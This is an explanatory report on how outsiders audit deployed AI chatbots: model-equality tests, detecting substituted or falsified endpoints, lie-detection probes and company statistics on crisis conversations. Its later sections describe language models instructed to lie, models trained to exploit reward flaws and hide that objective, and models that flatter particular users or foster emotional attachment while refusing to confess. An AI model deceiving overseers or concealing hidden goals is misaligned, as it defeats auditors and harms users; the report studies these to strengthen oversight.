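Because replies vary, a mismatch between two of them does not show that they came from different models. An auditor has to compare the two systems' distributions, meaning how often each gives each possible reply. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to do this. The auditor chooses some prompts and collects replies from a trusted reference, such as a copy of weights that the developer has published, then sends the same prompts to an endpoint, an address at which a company offers the model to software developers. The null hypothesis is that, for these prompts, both sets of replies come from the same distribution.

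Counting identical replies would not work, because two long replies are hardly ever identical even when they come from the same model. Gao and colleagues instead line up two replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. This count, which is related to the Hamming distance used in coding theory, is their measure of similarity. The distance between the two systems is then:

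distance = S(reference, reference) + S(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × S(reference, endpoint)

Here S is the average similarity between two different replies drawn from the sources in brackets. Statisticians call this kind of distance the maximum mean discrepancy. If the two systems are the same, replies from one should be about as similar to the other's replies as they are to each other, so the distance should be close to zero.

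Chance alone will produce some distance, and the auditor can use a permutation test to find out how much. The auditor pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these random splits in which the distance is at least as large as the real one. If the p-value is below a limit set in advance, often 5%, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. With a 5% limit, an endpoint identical to the reference will fail up to 5% of the time.

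### A worked example

Suppose an auditor asks a yes-or-no medical question and collects ten answers from the reference and ten from the endpoint. Of the 20 answers, 12 are "No" and eight are "Yes". Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The table shows how the result depends on how many of the "No" answers came from each system.

| "No" from the reference | "No" from the endpoint | Distance | p-value |
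|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | −0.11 | 1.00 |
| 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | −0.02 | 0.65 |
| 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

In the third row, the reference's ten answers form 45 pairs, of which 29 match (28 pairs of "No" and one of "Yes"), for an average similarity of 0.644. For the endpoint, 21 of 45 pairs match, or 0.467. Of the 100 pairs with one answer from each system, 44 match, or 0.44. The distance is 0.644 + 0.467 − 2 × 0.44, or about 0.23. There are 184,756 ways to assign ten of the 20 answers to the reference and the other ten to the endpoint, and 31,372 of them give a distance at least this large, so the p-value is 0.17. The auditor can't reject the null hypothesis, even though the endpoint answered "Yes" three times as often as the reference.

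A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given kind. Ten answers to one prompt give a test little power, so auditors use many prompts. If 25 prompts each showed the difference in the third row, the p-value would be far below 0.001.

Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. They compared original models with watermarked versions, whose text carries a hidden statistical mark, and with quantized versions, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. The median power, or probability of detecting a change, was 77.4% at the 5% significance level. Even on a harder version of the test, it always detected outright swaps between models, except within the Llama family, where the power was about 75% for some pairs. The test also usually detected further training on computer code, even though the prompts were Wikipedia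 passages. An auditor can thus often detect a change in a model without resending the sensitive prompts from the original audit.

The test compares each position in the replies separately, so it misses some differences no matter how many replies the auditor collects. Suppose two systems each choose between two answers with equal probability. One answers "heads heads" or "tails tails", and the other answers "heads tails" or "tails heads". They never give the same answer, but the test measures a distance of zero between them because both give heads and tails equally often in each place.

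### Endpoints that differed from the published weights

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted an endpoint if it matched either the full-precision weights or a common 16-bit version, using a p-value threshold of 1%. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Microsoft's Azure and Together AI had no failures. If every endpoint had served one of the accepted versions, chance would have produced less than one failure on average. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The researchers released their code and more than a million replies, so others can check the result.

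A failed test shows that an endpoint differs from the reference, but not why, or whether the company meant to deceive anyone. Perplexity's replies seemed less varied than those from Meta's weights, which a different sampling setting could explain. Even so, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did.

The distance is also an imperfect guide to whether an endpoint performs worse. Gao and colleagues found that, on a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints correlated only moderately with the gap in their accuracy. If an endpoint failed, an auditor concerned about suicidal users would still have to repeat the original safety test on it.

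Each audit cost less than a dollar, so regular checks are affordable even for a small non-profit group.

### When only some requests go to another model

A company can save money by replacing the model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a provider that sends a random share of requests to a quantized copy. When the copy answered 20% of requests, the test by Gao and colleagues did no better than chance. Asking models to identify themselves is simpler, but they usually named only their family and developer, and a hidden instruction to claim another name made even those answers unreliable. Exam scores barely differed between the original and quantized models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantized version scored 77.8%.

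Small substitutions are even harder to detect because honest providers also differ from one another. They choose their own temperature, hidden instructions and penalties for repeated words, usually without documenting them. An auditor who treats these differences as substitutions will accuse honest companies. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore widens the null hypothesis to include a range of legitimate settings. Two earlier tests, including an adapted version of the one by Gao and colleagues, had zero power to detect a provider that used a different model for 10% of its replies when they made the same allowance and used 200 requests.

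The company's own method requires a copy of the claimed model, which the auditor uses to score how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. An unusual temperature shifts all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature that best centres them. Individual replies from a substitute model still stand out after this adjustment, so the auditor counts the replies that score more than three standard deviations above expectation and compares that count with what the claimed model normally produces.

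With 200 requests and 10% substitution, this method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false positive rate in simulated audits was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest endpoints. But it never detected the substitution in one setting, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, taken from the developer's own platform. It detected the same release from another provider 69% of the time with 200 requests. The failure matters because an older release is one of the more likely substitutes.

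### Tests that use token probabilities

Some endpoints return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These probabilities contain far more information than the chosen token alone, and changes to a model's weights usually alter them. Chauvin and colleagues check for such changes by sending the single letter "x" and requesting one token in return. They repeat the request, average each token's log probability, and use a permutation test to compare the averages from two periods.

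In experiments on small open models, this method could detect a single step of further training. Testing an endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one was at xAI's 14. All but three of the suspected changes affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed a change, but the researchers flagged only shifts that were very large compared with the endpoint's own history.

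The method works only where companies return token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them. Companies can also stop returning them.

### Recomputing a reply

An auditor who has the weights can check a reply by rerunning the computation, but can't require an exact match, because rounding differs between machines and between workloads. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of a large open model on the same prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different outputs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions this result and proposes a check that tolerates such noise.

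One method requires the provider and the auditor to use the same random seed. With a shared seed, more than 98% of the tokens in the auditor's recomputation match the provider's, and where they differ there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The auditor measures how far each of the provider's tokens scores below the top-scoring token in the recomputation, and averages this gap over many tokens. The method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but needed thousands to detect subtler changes.

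Such checks could help companies as well as auditors. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and sometimes caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts.

An auditor can check replies from ordinary use only if the provider discloses how it samples tokens and lets outsiders set the seed. Otherwise, the auditor can check only replies at temperature 0, and a dishonest provider could use the audited model for those and a cheaper one for the rest.

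Engineers can also remove the noise at its source. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that checks tokens before releasing them to the user and goes back to correct any that fail. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces computation by rechecking only the steps at which two tokens are nearly tied. Rechecking 15% to 19% of steps was enough to make the output of two open models repeatable at temperature 0. If a provider's output were fully repeatable, an auditor with the same weights, software and hardware could check whether the provider's output exactly matched their own.

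### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A company could in principle prove which model it runs without revealing the model's weights. It would first publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that ties the company to one set of weights. It would then attach to each reply a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that those weights produced the reply but discloses nothing else about them. If an auditor had tested the model with those weights, users could confirm that the same model was answering them.

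Proving that a reply came from a particular model takes too much computation for everyday chat. Karvonen and colleagues cite figures for two systems, both applied to models much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. One system takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. The other, with a 13-billion-parameter model, would take an estimated 23 days to prepare the commitments for a 2,000-token reply and 18 days to prove it.

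Secure hardware adds far less computing overhead. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot secretly read or alter. The chip can issue a signed certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the software and weights loaded there. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without this protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced about 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to begin a reply. With a single request, it was 15% slower overall.

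Users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the chatbot company. They would also need a published fingerprint of the audited weights to compare with the certificate, and software that outsiders can inspect. For a product like ChatGPT, the certificate would have to cover the hidden instructions and filters too. The main obstacle is that an outside auditor cannot make providers adopt the technology.

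### What a match or an alarm means

Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, so they can only compare one service with another. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, do this for resellers. They ask about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even its wrong answers are often repeatable, and use the answers as a fingerprint. They found that 7 of 28 endpoints did not match their references. Once they had recorded the reference answers, checking an endpoint that claimed to offer GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also fingerprints trusted endpoints, including some for Claude and GPT models, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the share of requests that a reseller diverts.

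These tests can expose a dishonest reseller, but if the reference is the developer's own service, they can't show whether the developer is honest. To check the developer, an auditor could save a sample of replies on the day of the audit and compare later replies with it. A match would be evidence that the endpoint had not changed, but it would not cover the consumer app or the information the app stores about each user.

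An alarm is just as hard to interpret, because legitimate updates also set it off. If a company fixes a failure that an auditor reported, the repaired model will no longer match the one in the audit. Chauvin and colleagues' method cannot distinguish a new model from new computing equipment, and they got few explanations when they asked providers. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. Alarms would be more useful if companies had to announce their updates, because an auditor could then repeat the safety test after each announced update and investigate any unannounced change.

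A provider may also recognise the auditor. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that spots well-known test questions, answers them with the advertised model and uses a cheaper one for other requests. An hourly request containing only the letter "x" would also be easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues think that this trick could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that its discovery would hurt a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Auditors can make the trick harder by writing new questions for each test, as Fang and colleagues do, or by sending questions from many ordinary accounts.

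Even perfect proof that the public is served the audited model would not show that the model behaves well. If the audited model gave dangerous replies to 2% of risky prompts, a certified copy will do the same. If more people in crisis began to use the product, the share of all replies that are dangerous could rise while the model still passed every identity test.

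## An experiment on how much access, data and compute an auditor needs

Companies resist opening a model's internals to auditors because doing so could expose trade secrets and personal data. An auditor without that access might still get permission to send more queries, or a grant to pay for computing. Goyal and colleagues simulated an auditor to measure how far such resources can make up for missing access, recording how well it did with each combination of access, data and compute. Access mattered little for measuring unequal treatment of two groups, but a great deal for catching falsified answers. For detecting lies, a little access to the internals brought most of the benefit.

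### How the experiment works

The researchers choose what the auditor should find out and how to measure error. They then train a probe, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor. The probe receives whatever the auditor could see and outputs an answer. Because the researchers know the right answer in every case, they can score the probe on examples it was not trained on.

Access, data and compute each limit the probe. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's answers. Higher levels add the scores or probabilities behind those answers, then the activations of the hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), starting with those nearest the output. Data is the number of queries or transcripts, and compute is the number of parameters in the probe.

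The researchers train probes for every combination on this grid, 64 times each with different random choices. They then draw contour lines through the combinations that perform equally well. If a line runs from "much access, few queries" to "little access, many queries", an auditor can make up for less access with more queries. If adding queries never moves the auditor to a line with better performance, queries can't substitute for access.

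The method requires full access to the models and knowledge of the true answers, so an auditor could not run it on ChatGPT. It is meant to inform rules and negotiations about what auditors should get.

### Measuring a fairness gap

The first task was to estimate a model's demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a positive prediction. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15.

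Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers. Each took five numbers, one of which marked the group, and answered yes or no. To produce a wide range of gaps, the researchers rewarded some classifiers during training for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it. The probe estimated the gap from between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group. The researchers compared its estimate with the gap on a separate sample of 10,000 points.

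Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least about 10,000 parameters. Access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no answers alone were enough for a fairly accurate estimate.

The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers. Suppose a model approves about half of each group, and an auditor estimates the gap by subtracting one observed approval rate from the other. With 100 queries split evenly between the groups, the standard error is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 0.10. With 400 queries, it is 0.05.

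The effect of compute is less likely to carry over, because subtracting two percentages takes almost no computing. The probe had a harder task, since for 100 queries it received 5,450 numbers, made up of the inputs and the distances between every pair of points. The smallest probes could fit only one neuron in each hidden layer. Other ways of presenting the data gave similar results, but an auditor who can do the subtraction directly doesn't need a large probe.

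### Detecting falsified answers

A company that knows which queries come from an auditor can answer them differently from everyone else's. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. According to that report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators' search results then looked cleaner than the advertising people actually saw.

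In the second task, the probe had to detect when a company reported the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor sent. (Goyal and colleagues call this manipulation, but they don't mean a chatbot manipulating its users.) They trained 1,500 small classifiers and gave the probe equal numbers of honest and falsified answers. To make the cheating subtle, they looked for inputs to each query that produced the opposite answer with similar confidence, and substituted the one most like the original.

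The probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random falsified answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.50 no matter how much data and compute it had. On average across all amounts of data and compute, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input and probably keeps traces of it that later layers lose.

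Even with those gains, the average was only about 0.69, though it includes probes trained on a single query per classifier, which barely beat chance. Going beyond about 100 queries per classifier helped little, and larger probes rarely helped.

The value of access also depended on how carefully the company cheated. In another version, the researchers swapped in the nearest input that had the opposite answer, without matching the confidence. The model was usually unsure about such inputs, so the raw score alone exposed the cheating almost perfectly.

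In the experiment, the probe had access to the model's activations but not its weights. An auditor with the weights could rerun the query and would not need a trained probe.

### Catching a cheat from the outside

Without any internals, an auditor can still catch falsified answers by including some queries whose true answers they already know, for example because they asked the public version of the product. Godinot and colleagues calculate the chance that such check queries expose a company:

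chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

Here n is the number of audit queries, m is the number of answers the company falsifies, k is the number of check queries, and q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a check query as one.

A company may have to falsify very few answers to hide the part of a fairness gap that exceeds the permitted limit. It must change at least that excess multiplied by the number of queries about the smaller group. The table applies both formulas to an audit with 400 queries, split evenly between two groups, and q = 0.8.

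| Excess gap to hide | Answers to falsify | Detection with 5 check queries | Detection with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 2% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10% | 64% |
| 0.10 | 20 | 18% | 87% |

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to make a cheating company falsify more answers. The company first answers a much larger set of queries and commits to those answers. The auditor then retrieves a random part of them with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which entries someone reads from a database. The company cannot tell which answers the auditor reads, so to cheat it has to falsify many across the whole set.

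In simulations on three datasets, a company that hid half its unfairness was often about twice as likely to be caught under this protocol as in an ordinary audit. But on a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group was only 8% of the data, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 check queries. The calculation also assumes that the company makes enough changes to pass the audit, and a company that could pass with fewer would be less likely to be caught.

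The protocol works only if a regulator can impose it. Proofs that each answer came from the real model require even more cooperation, and *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) reports that they have not yet been adopted. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that most of these defences assume an honest auditor, and proposes comparing each auditor's new reports with their earlier ones to catch auditors who collude with the company.

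Check queries are harder to use with chatbots. A classifier normally gives the same answer every time, so a mismatch reveals cheating. Because a chatbot's answers vary, the auditor would have to compare many replies from both sources with a test such as the one by Gao and colleagues. Cheating would also take little effort, since a company whose chatbot fails on 2% of 400 crisis prompts could get a perfect score by replacing only eight replies.

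### Detecting lies by language models

The third task used four openly released language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city, and the model has hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the hidden instructions.

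The table shows the average AUROC for the largest probes. Each level of access includes the ones above it.

| What the probe saw | Transcripts | Mistral | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 100 | 0.614 | 0.791 | 0.688 | 0.697 |
| Reply text | 3,000 | 0.798 | 0.925 | 0.877 | 0.855 |
| Plus token probabilities | 100 | 0.691 | 0.788 | 0.728 | 0.701 |
| Plus token probabilities | 3,000 | 0.883 | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.884 |
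| Plus one hidden layer | 100 | 0.849 | 0.930 | 0.936 | 0.983 |
| Plus one hidden layer | 3,000 | 0.961 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Plus five more hidden layers | 100 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 0.946 | 0.984 |
| Plus five more hidden layers | 3,000 | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.998 |

Most of the gain from access came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

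The table also shows how many more transcripts an auditor would need to make up for having less access. For Gemma, 3,000 transcripts with token probabilities (0.932) were about as good as 100 transcripts with one hidden layer (0.930), so an auditor who could not see that layer would need 30 times as many transcripts to do as well. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with token probabilities (0.883) matched 180 with a hidden layer (0.884), a ratio of about 17. For Llama and Qwen, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer beat 3,000 without it, so adding transcripts did not make up for the missing layer within the range tested.

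These transcripts also take more work to produce than ordinary queries. Somebody has to label each one as honest or a lie, which means establishing what answer the model would normally give. An auditor given unlimited queries could still lack the labelled lies needed to train a probe.

### How far the lie results depend on the probe

Goyal and colleagues note that their figures are lower bounds, since a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The text-only figures could be far too low. The lies were wrong answers to simple factual questions and the honest replies were right, so an auditor with an encyclopaedia could have told them apart by reading. The text-only probe couldn't do this because it received only compressed word counts for each reply, without the word order. Access to the hidden layer might have added almost nothing to what a competent reader could learn from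 the text.

The design also affected how useful deeper layers appeared. The researchers compressed each layer to 256 numbers before giving it to the probe. With this compressed data, deeper layers seemed clearly useful only for Mistral, raising its score from 0.961 to 0.989. When the researchers fitted logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to the uncompressed data, the first available layer alone scored 0.994 and the others raised this only to 0.997.

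The detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, a user with an apparently harmful purpose asks a multiple-choice question, and the model picks an answer it would not normally give. The detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 there, no better than chance. More training data usually made probes with hidden layers slightly worse on new kinds of lies, perhaps because they fit the kind they trained on too closely.

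An auditor of a deployed chatbot would mostly encounter unfamiliar lies, and lies would be rarer than in the experiment, where they made up roughly half the replies. Most of the replies a detector flagged could therefore be false alarms, as with automated judges of rare failures. A chatbot can also manipulate someone without lying, for instance by making a lonely user feel guilty about ending a conversation, and a lie detector isn't designed to detect that.

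### The search for a hidden objective

An earlier experiment tested human auditors with an auditing game, in which researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask teams who don't know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the game in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to the API did not.

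This result supports Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is not enough, and it fits the finding that access matters most when someone is hiding something. But the experiment was one game with one model, and only one team lacked deeper access, so differences in skill or luck could have affected the result. It also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. Varying one resource at a time could separate their effects, but human teams can't play again once they know the answer.

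Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent that can repeat the search as often as needed. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations. The best result, 58.0%, came from a black-box tool in which a second model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by an average of almost four percentage points on the versions with the stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes ignored useful tools,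 followed false leads from noisy ones, or failed to work out what the evidence meant.

Access to internals therefore helps only auditors who can use it well. The best black-box tools made the target continue raw text, write the user's next message or begin its reply with words chosen by the agent. Consumer apps usually allow none of these, so a chat window usually isn't enough to run such tools.

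An outsider might find some hidden behaviours and miss others. Ordinary chat reliably exposed the versions that tried to make users emotionally attached to them, because they did so in many conversations. It rarely exposed the versions that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally, and none of the tools that used the model's internals helped with those versions either. When a tool made the model write messages as a user, the agent found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions, because many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. If a chatbot treats only one kind of user badly, an auditor first has to think of posing as that kind of user.

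### Why more queries cannot replace conversation logs

Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to conversation logs, although they list it among the resources that others could add to the grid. None of their tasks required the auditor to know how people use a product. In the fairness task, for instance, the auditor's queries came from the same distribution that the researchers used to calculate the true gap. A real auditor would have to guess who uses the model and what they ask. Extra test queries or full access to the weights would not reveal this, so the auditor still needs the logs, or a count taken from them, to estimate a rate in deployment.

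## Companies' own counts from private conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT's weekly users, and of all messages, that showed possible signs of three problems. One is emotional reliance, an attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, obligations or wellbeing. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the shares of users into numbers of people by assuming about 800 million weekly users.

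| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users belong in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The weekly figures also don't measure how many people are affected over a year. The annual number would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and about 62 million if they were different people every week.

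### How definitions and errors change the count

The two figures on suicide use different definitions. The 0.15% is the share of users who gave explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the 0.05% is a share of messages and also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Someone who writes that their family would be better off without them might count towards the second figure but not the first. If OpenAI had applied the wider definition to users, the share would probably have been well above 0.15%.

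OpenAI relies on software to find these conversations. As with Transluce's automated judges, mistakes matter more when the thing the software looks for is rare:

measured share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Sensitivity, which OpenAI calls recall, is the share of real cases that the software catches. The false-positive rate is the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. Epidemiologists rearrange this equation to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. The table applies the rearranged equation to a measured share of 0.15% among 800 million users.

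| False-positive rate | Real cases if the software catches 90% | If it catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 million | 2.4 million |
| 0.05% | 890,000 | 1.6 million |
| 0.10% | 440,000 | 800,000 |
| 0.14% | 90,000 | 160,000 |

If the software caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.14% of unaffected users, more than nine in ten of the people it flagged would be unaffected, because real cases are so rare.

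Counting users instead of messages adds to the problem, because each message is another chance to flag a user by mistake. If each user sent 50 messages a week and the mistakes were independent, three false alarms per 100,000 messages would flag about 0.15% of users each week, even if none were suicidal.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases to be useful. It calls the published shares its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially. But it did not publish the software's error rates with them or say whether it had corrected for errors, so readers can't tell which row of the table is closest to the truth.

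### Improvements without a starting rate

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had reduced the rate of replies that fell short of the company's standards in real conversations. It estimated the reduction at 65% for psychosis, mania and similar problems, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance.

OpenAI did not give the failure rates. A 65% reduction could take the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, a 3.5% failure rate would mean about 18 poor replies in every million messages, and a 0.35% rate would mean about two. Readers therefore have an estimate of how many people in crisis use ChatGPT, but not of how often it gives them a poor reply.

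OpenAI published scores from its own tests, which contained more than 1,000 conversations on each subject. The updated model met OpenAI's standards in 91% of the conversations on suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. On psychosis, mania and similar problems, the score rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The standards are also open to dispute, since the clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

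Later publications do not show whether the share of users in crisis has risen or fallen. In 2026, OpenAI gave Transluce anonymised patterns from users' chats and released MentalHealthBench, but the conversations in that test are synthetic, so it can't measure that share. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan called for transparency reports with regular figures and stated definitions and methods. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its future measurements might not be comparable with past ones, because its definitions and software would keep changing. A company can change both and keep its figures comparable by running the old and new versions on the same sample and publishing both results.

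Regular reporting is feasible. In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Anthropic said that every six months it would repeat a study of how people use Claude for work. It also published the data so outside researchers could review the results.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic produced that study with Clio, a tool that summarises large numbers of conversations without staff having to read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool works. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights.

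Suppose a nurse names her hospital and asks Claude to help her word a complaint about her manager. A small model first reads the conversation and answers an analyst's question, such as what task the user wants done. It has instructions to leave out private details, so its answer might be "help wording a workplace complaint". Each answer is called a facet. Ordinary software can extract simpler facets, such as the number of messages.

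Clio then groups similar answers into clusters. A second model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. A method called k-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats these last two steps until the clusters stop changing. The nurse's conversation would probably join others about disputes at work. An analysis can have thousands of clusters.

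A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again leaving out private details. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. It checks the number of accounts because one person could have a hundred conversations about the same rare illness. Another model then checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that could still identify a person or a small group, such as a business with 15 employees. Clio arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

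The minimum cluster sizes also hide rare failures. If a chatbot gave instructions for suicide in one of a million conversations, Clio would not show it to a researcher. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Anthropic's assurance in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations applies only to research. In safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and can trace results to individual accounts. A few authorised staff can also read flagged conversations. In one investigation, Anthropic found and banned a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write search-engine spam.

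### Tests of Clio's accuracy and privacy

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set covering 18 harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of the difference to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also made the artificial conversations worse. Staff also read 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful, and found that 96% of the summaries were accurate.

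These figures are about topics, but an auditor would more often want to know how the chatbot behaved or what state the user was in. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) cautions that the original tests did not cover such judgments and that nobody should cite the published accuracy to support them.

Anthropic has also used Clio to find mistakes in its existing safety classifiers. A count based on those classifiers alone would have missed some concerning conversations and included harmless ones. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for concerning content and compared the scores with the classifiers' results. In a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations. They had also flagged harmless requests, including job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons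 & Dragons characters.

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the clusters that passed its checks. In 2026, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from a set of published clusters. The team identified no one, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), however, report in *CLIOPATRA* that they could extract medical histories from up to 65% of artificial medical conversations in tests on their own copy of Clio. Anthropic considers such attacks extremely difficult against the live system. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit did not rule them out, and that layers of filters do not replace a formal guarantee.

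### Differential privacy

The best-known formal guarantee is differential privacy. It requires that the published result be almost as likely whether or not any one person's data is included:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here M is the procedure that produces the result, and it must involve some randomness. D and D′ are any two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and S is any set of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most about 11% more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.11. If ε is 1, one person's data can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely. The guarantee holds even if an attacker knows, or has written, every other conversation in the dataset.

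A company can achieve this for a simple count by adding random noise. If each person can change the count by at most one, the noise can come from a Laplace distribution, whose probability density at x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Adding or removing one person then shifts the distribution of the noisy count by at most one, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

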